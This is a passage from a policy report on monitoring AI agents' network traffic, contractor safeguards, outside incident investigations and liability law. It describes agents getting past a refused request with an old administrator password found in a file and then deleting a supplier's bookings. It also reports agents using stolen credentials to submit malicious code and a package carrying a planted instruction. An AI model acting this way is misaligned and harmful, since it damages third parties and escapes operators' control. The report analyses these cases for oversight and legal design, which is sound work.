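Masking an engineer's name as U-07 doesn't hide who it is if the shop has only one engineer. Software also has to read a message before it can mask it, so if the contractor's equipment decrypts the traffic, the contractor's administrators could still read all of it. The shop could avoid this by decrypting and masking the traffic itself and sending out only the masked alerts, but it would then have to maintain the equipment.

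A US Senate bill would require some of these steps for cameras that read licence plates, another kind of monitoring that private companies supply. The bill would mandate written approval for searches and an audit log, according to CBS News' *Sen. Josh Hawley introduces bill aimed at stopping abuse of Flock cameras*. Agencies would have to delete drivers' data within 10 days unless they were conducting a criminal investigation.

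### Four difficult contractors

The contract would be harder to write if the contractor also sold AI models, wanted to use the traffic in its own products, employed analysts abroad or suffered a breach. The main rules answer some of these problems better than others:

| Contractor | Section 663 | Federal procurement rules | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also sells AI models | Limits its use of traffic but doesn't disqualify it | Agency can demand safeguards or reject it | No specific rule on competing interests |
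| Wants to improve its product | Bars unrelated products; unclear for detectors | Contract can forbid training | Needs the client's permission and a legal basis |
| Employs analysts abroad | No restriction | Contract can restrict who has access | Allows it with safeguards |
| Is itself breached | No duty to report | Depends on the contract; one or eight hours under DHS's clause | Must tell its client without undue delay |

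A company that sells AI models could win a contract to monitor federal agencies' agents, some of which run on a competitor's model. It would then see which tasks the competitor's model fails at and which planted instructions it wrongly follows. Using that knowledge to design its own model would break section 663's limit on use, but the government would struggle to prove the violation. Procurement rules can reduce the risk by requiring the company to keep its monitoring staff separate from its product staff.

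A contractor might discover that agents running on its own model are breaking into an agency. Section 663 allows the contractor to tell DHS but doesn't require it to, and the contractor would have a strong reason to describe the event as a minor fault. The contract should therefore require prompt reports and give someone outside the company access to the raw alerts.

Similar conflicts can arise when specialists move into government. ExecutiveGov describes the BRIDGE AI Act, a House bill for a pilot programme that would bring AI specialists into CISA from private companies and elsewhere. These specialists could be very useful for interpreting agents' records, but CISA would need to keep them off cases involving their former employers.

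Section 663 allows a contractor to use an agency's false alarms to adjust that agency's own detector, because this protects the agency. It's less clear whether the contractor may then sell the improved detector to a bank. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that their AI contracts should forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent.

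Under the GDPR, a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes legally responsible for that use, as if it had collected the data itself. An American shop should check its contract for a clause that lets the contractor use data "to improve our services", because that could cover almost any kind of training.

Section 663 lets firms access agency traffic "regardless of the location". This was probably meant to cover equipment inside internet providers' networks, but read literally it includes an analyst in another country. A standard DHS clause bars people who aren't US citizens from the department's computer systems unless the department grants a waiver, so it restricts access by nationality more than by location. Under the GDPR, letting an analyst outside Europe view a log stored in Germany counts as sending the data abroad. Hawley's camera bill would require data to stay in the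 United States, but a rule that covers only storage might not prevent someone abroad from viewing it.

### When contractors broke the rules

In 2018 and 2019, while US Customs and Border Protection was testing facial recognition on travellers at the border, a subcontractor called Perceptics copied travellers' images to its own network without permission, and hackers then broke into that network. The DHS inspector general reported in 2020 that the incident had compromised about 184,000 images, at least 19 of which appeared on the dark web. According to press reports at the time, Perceptics had wanted to use the images to improve its own software.

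DHS's rules already forbade Perceptics, the subcontractor, to copy the images. The inspector general found that the agency's security had also been inadequate, since Perceptics could take the images from an unencrypted device. These were photographs, but a contractor could copy a log of agents' sessions in the same way. The view-only access in the shop's contract would have made the copying much harder.

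In 2013, Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, used his access to copy classified documents about the agency's surveillance and gave them to journalists. The case shows how much one administrator can take, but the documents also revealed the bulk collection of phone records, which a federal appeals court later held was unlawful. Contract terms that keep traffic secret should therefore leave staff a safe way to report misuse to an inspector general or Congress.

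GAO's 2016 audit of EINSTEIN, described earlier, provides little evidence about how contractors handled the traffic.

### Terms for outside investigators

Section 663 doesn't cover outsiders who investigate a private company's agents, and the company can largely set the terms. Wijk and colleagues published the main terms of their investigation at OpenAI, which gave them far more material than outsiders usually get. OpenAI first invited them for two days and supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set.

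The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. Before they started, the researchers had obtained the right to describe the general terms of their access.

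METR wants broader access in future investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what it thinks investigators need, which can be compared with what they got at OpenAI:

| What METR wants | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
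| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

The investigation also had an unusual conflict of interest. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials to submit malicious code was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they could not rule this out. Using another company's model might have helped, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential records.

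A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes, and suggested that a law should require this for sufficiently severe incidents. Such a law would make it harder for a company to choose the questions or edit the answers. It would also need rules on confidentiality, because the records could reveal trade secrets, customers' data and attack methods that work.

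Investigators can have breaches too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker got into a researcher's publicly accessible machine, asked an agent there to reveal its access key, and used the key for three weeks. The attacker's use of public models was worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests often use models heavily.

In May, METR accidentally exposed a database through a flaw in a public website. METR had intended the database to hold only records from less sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some sensitive ones. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no evidence that attackers had read the data.

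METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems and expanded its logging. A company can reduce the risk further by having investigators work on its premises, as OpenAI did, provided the raw records stay there. But the investigators then depend on the company for their computers, their data and the time to read it.

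## Liability protection for those who are monitored or who assist

A contractor could be sued over the large amount of traffic it sees, and the shop could be sued for decrypting other people's messages or for any damage its agent does. US law protects firms that help the government monitor, and separately protects firms that monitor their own systems or share what they find. A company whose own incident comes to light gets much less protection.

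| | Helping DHS monitor federal traffic | Monitoring your own system or sharing threats | Having your own incident revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Lawsuit bar in section 663 | Lawsuit bars in the Sharing Act | Limits on how others may obtain or use some of the information |
| What ends the protection | Breaking the section's limits or the contract with DHS | Monitoring for another purpose; sharing personal details known to be irrelevant | Giving the information to someone the rule doesn't cover |
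| What a victim can still sue over | Misuse of the traffic | Damage, and mistaken blocking | The incident itself |

### Firms that help the government

Under section 663 of the U.S. Code, "no cause of action shall lie in any court" against a private firm for helping DHS run EINSTEIN. A cause of action is a legal ground for suing, so the case fails even if the firm did exactly what the plaintiff alleges. For example, if an internet provider following DHS's list of malicious addresses blocks a harmless email to the benefits agency, and the sender misses the deadline to bid for a contract as a result, the sender can't sue the provider.

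The firm's help must comply with both the section and the firm's contract with DHS. A provider that sold agency traffic to an advertiser would break the limits described in the previous section and lose its protection. The effect of a smaller breach is less clear, because the statute doesn't specify how serious a breach must be to remove the protection. If the contract required deletion after 30 days and the firm kept its data for 60, a plaintiff could argue that the protection no longer applied. The firm would reply that the late deletion had nothing to do with the plaintiff's complaint.

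A firm that loses the protection is liable only if the plaintiff shows that it broke another law, such as the Wiretap Act.

### Firms that monitor themselves or share threats

The Sharing Act bars lawsuits over monitoring and, in a separate provision, lawsuits over sharing or receiving cyber threat indicators. It also requires courts to dismiss these cases "promptly", a word that section 663 lacks. A quick dismissal is valuable to a small business, which might not be able to afford years of litigation even if it won.

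The monitoring bar protects the shop, or a contractor with its written consent, only while they are looking for cybersecurity threats.

Sharing has more conditions:

- The information must be an indicator or a defensive measure (a way of stopping a threat), and the company must share it for a cybersecurity purpose.
- The company must first remove irrelevant personal information, as described earlier.
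- Both the sender and the recipient must protect the information against unauthorised access.
- A company that sends an indicator to the federal government electronically must generally use DHS's system. There are exceptions for follow-up messages about an indicator already shared and for a regulated company's messages to its federal regulator.

Under the last condition, the shop might not be protected from a lawsuit if it emailed an indicator to an FBI agent it knew, but it would be protected if it sent the same indicator through DHS.

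Neither bar has an exception for gross negligence, so even a grossly negligent company keeps its protection if it meets the conditions. The Act also doesn't require anyone to share an indicator, or to warn others or act after receiving one. If another shop had warned ours about the package with the planted instruction and ours had ignored the warning, a customer couldn't use the Act to argue that our shop had to respond. She might still be able to cite the ignored warning as evidence of negligence under ordinary law.

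The most important gap is that the Act permits a company to take defensive measures on its own system, such as blocking traffic, but bars lawsuits only over monitoring and sharing. If the contractor mistakes a harmless upload for a theft and the shop cuts off a supplier as a result, the supplier can sue. An internet provider that makes the same mistake while blocking traffic for DHS is protected.

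### A company whose own incident comes to light

The Sharing Act gives this company some control over who else learns what it told the government. Its exemption from public-records requests applies to state and local governments as well as federal agencies. But it doesn't protect the company's own copy of an indicator, which a customer could demand in a lawsuit.

The Act also preserves legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and its lawyer out of court. A client normally loses the privilege by showing the communication to an outsider. If the shop's lawyer quotes the planted instruction in a memo about the leak, the shop can still give the instruction to the federal government as an indicator without waiving its privilege over the memo. The clause doesn't mention sharing with other companies, so sending the memo to the delivery company could waive the privilege.

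The clause also doesn't make anything privileged that wasn't privileged before. A firewall log is an ordinary business record, and giving a copy to a lawyer doesn't change that. Even a report written for lawyers may not be protected from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a report by the security firm Mandiant to customers who were suing the bank over a data breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen Mandiant's work, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a very similar report even without the lawsuits.

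The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks to CISA goes further. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report. Plaintiffs also can't obtain the report, or documents the company created solely to prepare it, or use any of these as evidence. They can still demand traffic logs, because those existed before the report. The law is aimed at critical infrastructure, so it probably doesn't cover a small online shop.

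### When the agent damages a supplier's system

Suppose the coding agent is testing its repair when the delivery company's pricing service refuses a request. The agent finds an old administrator password in a settings file and logs in with it. It then deletes 3,000 scheduled deliveries, mistaking them for test data, and the company loses $200,000.

The shop's gateway decrypted and recorded the whole exchange. The shop gives the delivery company the records so that it can restore the bookings, and sends DHS an indicator describing what the agent did. Several people might now want to sue:

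| Who sues | Complaint | Does the Sharing Act bar the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery company | The agent destroyed its bookings | No |
| Delivery company | The shop decrypted its replies without its consent | Probably, if the shop was looking for threats |
| Customer | The gateway read her address | Probably, on the same condition |
| Customer | The shop passed on records that included her complaint | Only if the records count as an indicator and the shop removed personal details it knew were irrelevant |
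| Another supplier | The shop blocked it after a false alarm | No |
| The shop | Its monitoring contractor ignored the alerts | Probably not |

The delivery company's main claim survives because it concerns the agent's actions. The company would have had the same claim if the shop had never monitored anything, although it might have struggled to prove its case. Nothing in the Act stops the company from using the shop's records as evidence. The Act also preserves the shop's ordinary defences, so the shop could argue that the delivery company should have cancelled the old password. Section 663 doesn't protect the shop, because the shop wasn't operating DHS's equipment.

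The Act leaves agreements between private companies in place, so the shop can probably sue its contractor for failing to do the work. But if the shop had promised the delivery company never to record the company's replies, a court would have to decide whether that promise or the Act's bar on lawsuits prevailed.

The shop may also struggle to pass the $200,000 on to the agent's developer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

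There are good reasons to protect the shop from being sued over its monitoring, but not from the main claim over the deletion. If the shop could be sued for reading its agent's traffic, it might stop, and then nobody would notice the next break-in. Protecting it from the deletion claim would give it less reason to remove old passwords from its files, and would leave the delivery company to bear a loss caused by an agent it didn't choose or control.

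But a shop that remains liable for the damage has a reason to keep quiet about it, which is the main argument for broader liability protection.

### What it costs to disclose

Suppose a company's agents cause damage that could lead to a $10 million judgment. If the company says nothing, there is a 10% chance that it will have to pay, because the victim may never find out who was responsible. If it discloses the incident, the chance rises to 40%. Disclosure therefore raises its expected cost (the probability multiplied by the judgment) from $1 million to $4 million, an increase of $3 million.

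Different legal rules would change the numbers like this (in millions of dollars):

| Rule | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of disclosure | Extra cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| No lawsuits over monitoring or sharing | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Plaintiffs can't use the company's report, so the chance rises only to 25% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Judgment capped at $2.5 million for companies that disclose | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
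| No liability for companies that disclose | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| $30 million fine for concealment, with a 10% chance of being caught | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The Sharing Act's lawsuit bars make no difference here because they don't cover the damage. They would matter to a company that mainly feared privacy lawsuits.

Without a shield, a company that cared only about money would stay silent, and its victims would receive $1 million on average. With the cap, victims would receive the same average amount and would also learn about the incident. Full immunity would encourage disclosure more strongly, but victims would receive nothing, and the company would have little financial reason to prevent the next incident.

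A fine for concealment removes the advantage of staying silent without reducing what victims can recover. It also gives companies the strongest reason to prevent incidents, since an incident costs them $4 million whether or not they disclose it. But a small company couldn't pay $30 million, and the fine might lead some companies to stop monitoring, since they can't conceal incidents they don't know about. A law that imposed the fine would probably also have to require companies to keep and check logs.

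The results depend heavily on the 10% figure. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself, and outsiders have traced other incidents. Dickinson Wright describes a May attack involving hundreds of packages on RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", and OpenAI has said it is investigating. If a company had a 35% chance of paying even when it stayed silent, disclosure would add only $500,000. Better monitoring by the organisations that agents contact could therefore encourage disclosure without new liability protection.

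Disclosure can also reduce the damage. If an early warning let the victim halve its losses, the judgment would fall to $5 million and the expected cost of disclosure would be $2 million, $1 million more than that of silence. This calculation leaves out lost customers and legal fees, and real companies rarely know the probabilities involved.

Some states protect companies that took reasonable care. The law firm Crowell describes an Oklahoma law, in force since January 2026, for businesses that hold personal data. A business that used reasonable safeguards and gave the required notice of a breach avoids civil penalties under the law and can cite its compliance as a defence if sued under it. This kind of protection encourages businesses to prevent breaches and disclose those that occur, though companies and victims will disagree about which safeguards are reasonable for an AI agent.

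### Two bills with different approaches

The AI Agent Accountability Act would add liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on 1 October. According to MeriTalk, it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer crime law, in two ways:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
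- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

The existing law generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally, so the shop could argue that nobody there meant to enter the delivery company's system. Under the bill, a prosecutor could use the shop's own traffic records as evidence that it knew the risk, for example if they showed that the agent had used passwords it found three times before and the shop had kept running it. This might discourage operators from monitoring their agents' traffic. The rule for developers is better designed in this respect, because a developer with "reason to know" can't escape liability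 by avoiding the evidence.

Hawley compares agents to other products and predicts that companies facing liability would take more care in developing and training them (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Senators from both parties made a similar argument about incentives at a hearing on 30 September (Grande 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

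*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government at the same hearing to publish more about incidents. Greater liability can discourage this disclosure. If the bill doubled the likely judgment in the illustration to $20 million, the extra cost of disclosure would double to $6 million. Congress could reduce the conflict by combining the bill with a duty to report incidents and a penalty for concealing them.

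Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, by contrast, the findings of the investigations board described earlier would create no civil or criminal liability. Rep. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, sponsors the bill, and Rep. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, co-sponsors it. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would need a majority vote to open a case and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

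It is less clear how much plaintiffs could use the findings. Federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but courts can admit its investigators' separate factual reports. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, a victim might not be able to show a jury the board's conclusions, but could still read them to learn which logs to demand from the company.

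The two bills could work together. The board would explain what had happened, and victims and prosecutors would have to prove their cases with other evidence. But executives who could go to prison under Hawley's bill would have a strong reason not to speak openly to the board, even if nobody could use its findings against them. Investigators might need the power to compel testimony, with limits on how that testimony could be used in court.

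Hawley's approach faces more political resistance. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Some Democrats favor a similar approach. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

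### EPIC's objection to limiting liability

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, opposes new limits on cyber liability. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published on 13 November, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that AI systems have caused an alarming rise in the discovery of software weaknesses over the past six months. He considers this a dangerous time to protect large technology firms from lawsuits and state enforcement.

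Butler criticizes the U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Warner and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The bill isn't about AI agents, but it covers telecommunications companies, which carry agents' traffic, and could also cover some of their suppliers. A working group of officials and industry members would write voluntary security practices, and independent assessors would certify companies that followed them.

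EPIC made its economic argument before the bill, in testimony to a House subcommittee. It said that companies invest too little in security because much of the cost of a breach falls on the public. Liability makes the company bear more of that cost. EPIC values state enforcement for a similar reason, and it has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

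The sponsors made their case seven weeks before Butler's article, citing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that broke into at least nine US telecommunications companies. Cruz argued that voluntary practices are better than "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that the working group would review its practices every two years and update them after major incidents.

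Salt Typhoon also lends some support to EPIC's side. Biden administration officials said that basic measures, such as prompt updates and monitoring for unusual behaviour, would have made the campaign much harder and costlier, but not all companies had taken them voluntarily. Warner himself criticised the repeal of mandatory rules in 2025, and he and other Democrats warned that voluntary codes without penalties would let the hacking continue.

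Industry groups reply that companies won't report threats if reporting is legally risky. Robert Mayer of the trade association USTelecom asked Congress in December 2025 to renew the Sharing Act for the long term so that companies could report threats quickly and safely, according to USTelecom's *Effective Cybersecurity Requires “a Whole-of-Society” Approach*. USTelecom's members would benefit from the Act's liability protection.

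EPIC's argument is much stronger against protecting companies from liability for damage than against protecting them from liability for monitoring. A telecommunications company would have less reason to prevent a breach if its customers couldn't sue over it. Protecting the company from lawsuits over scanning its own network for intruders would let it spend more on scanning, and it would still have to pay for a breach. Mayer's argument is weak on liability for damage, because a need for safe reporting doesn't justify protecting a company from liability for whatever its report reveals.

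### Has legal protection increased sharing?

There is little evidence on whether liability protection increases sharing. The best available figure is the 93% fall in automated sharing through DHS between 2020 and 2022, described earlier. The Sharing Act's protections were in force throughout, so they were evidently not enough to keep sharing high. But sharing might have fallen further without them, and the loss of one major contributor greatly reduced the total.

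The Act's recent lapses offer a better way to test the claim. Researchers could compare the number of indicators companies shared during each lapse with the number they shared in the months before and after. If legal protection matters as much as industry groups say, sharing should have dropped sharply and then recovered. No such comparison appears to have been published. It would need careful interpretation, because the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown and some companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively.

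Aviation provides a more encouraging example. NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and other aviation workers. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, but many come from people who broke no rule, so the total doesn't show how much the protection encourages reporting.
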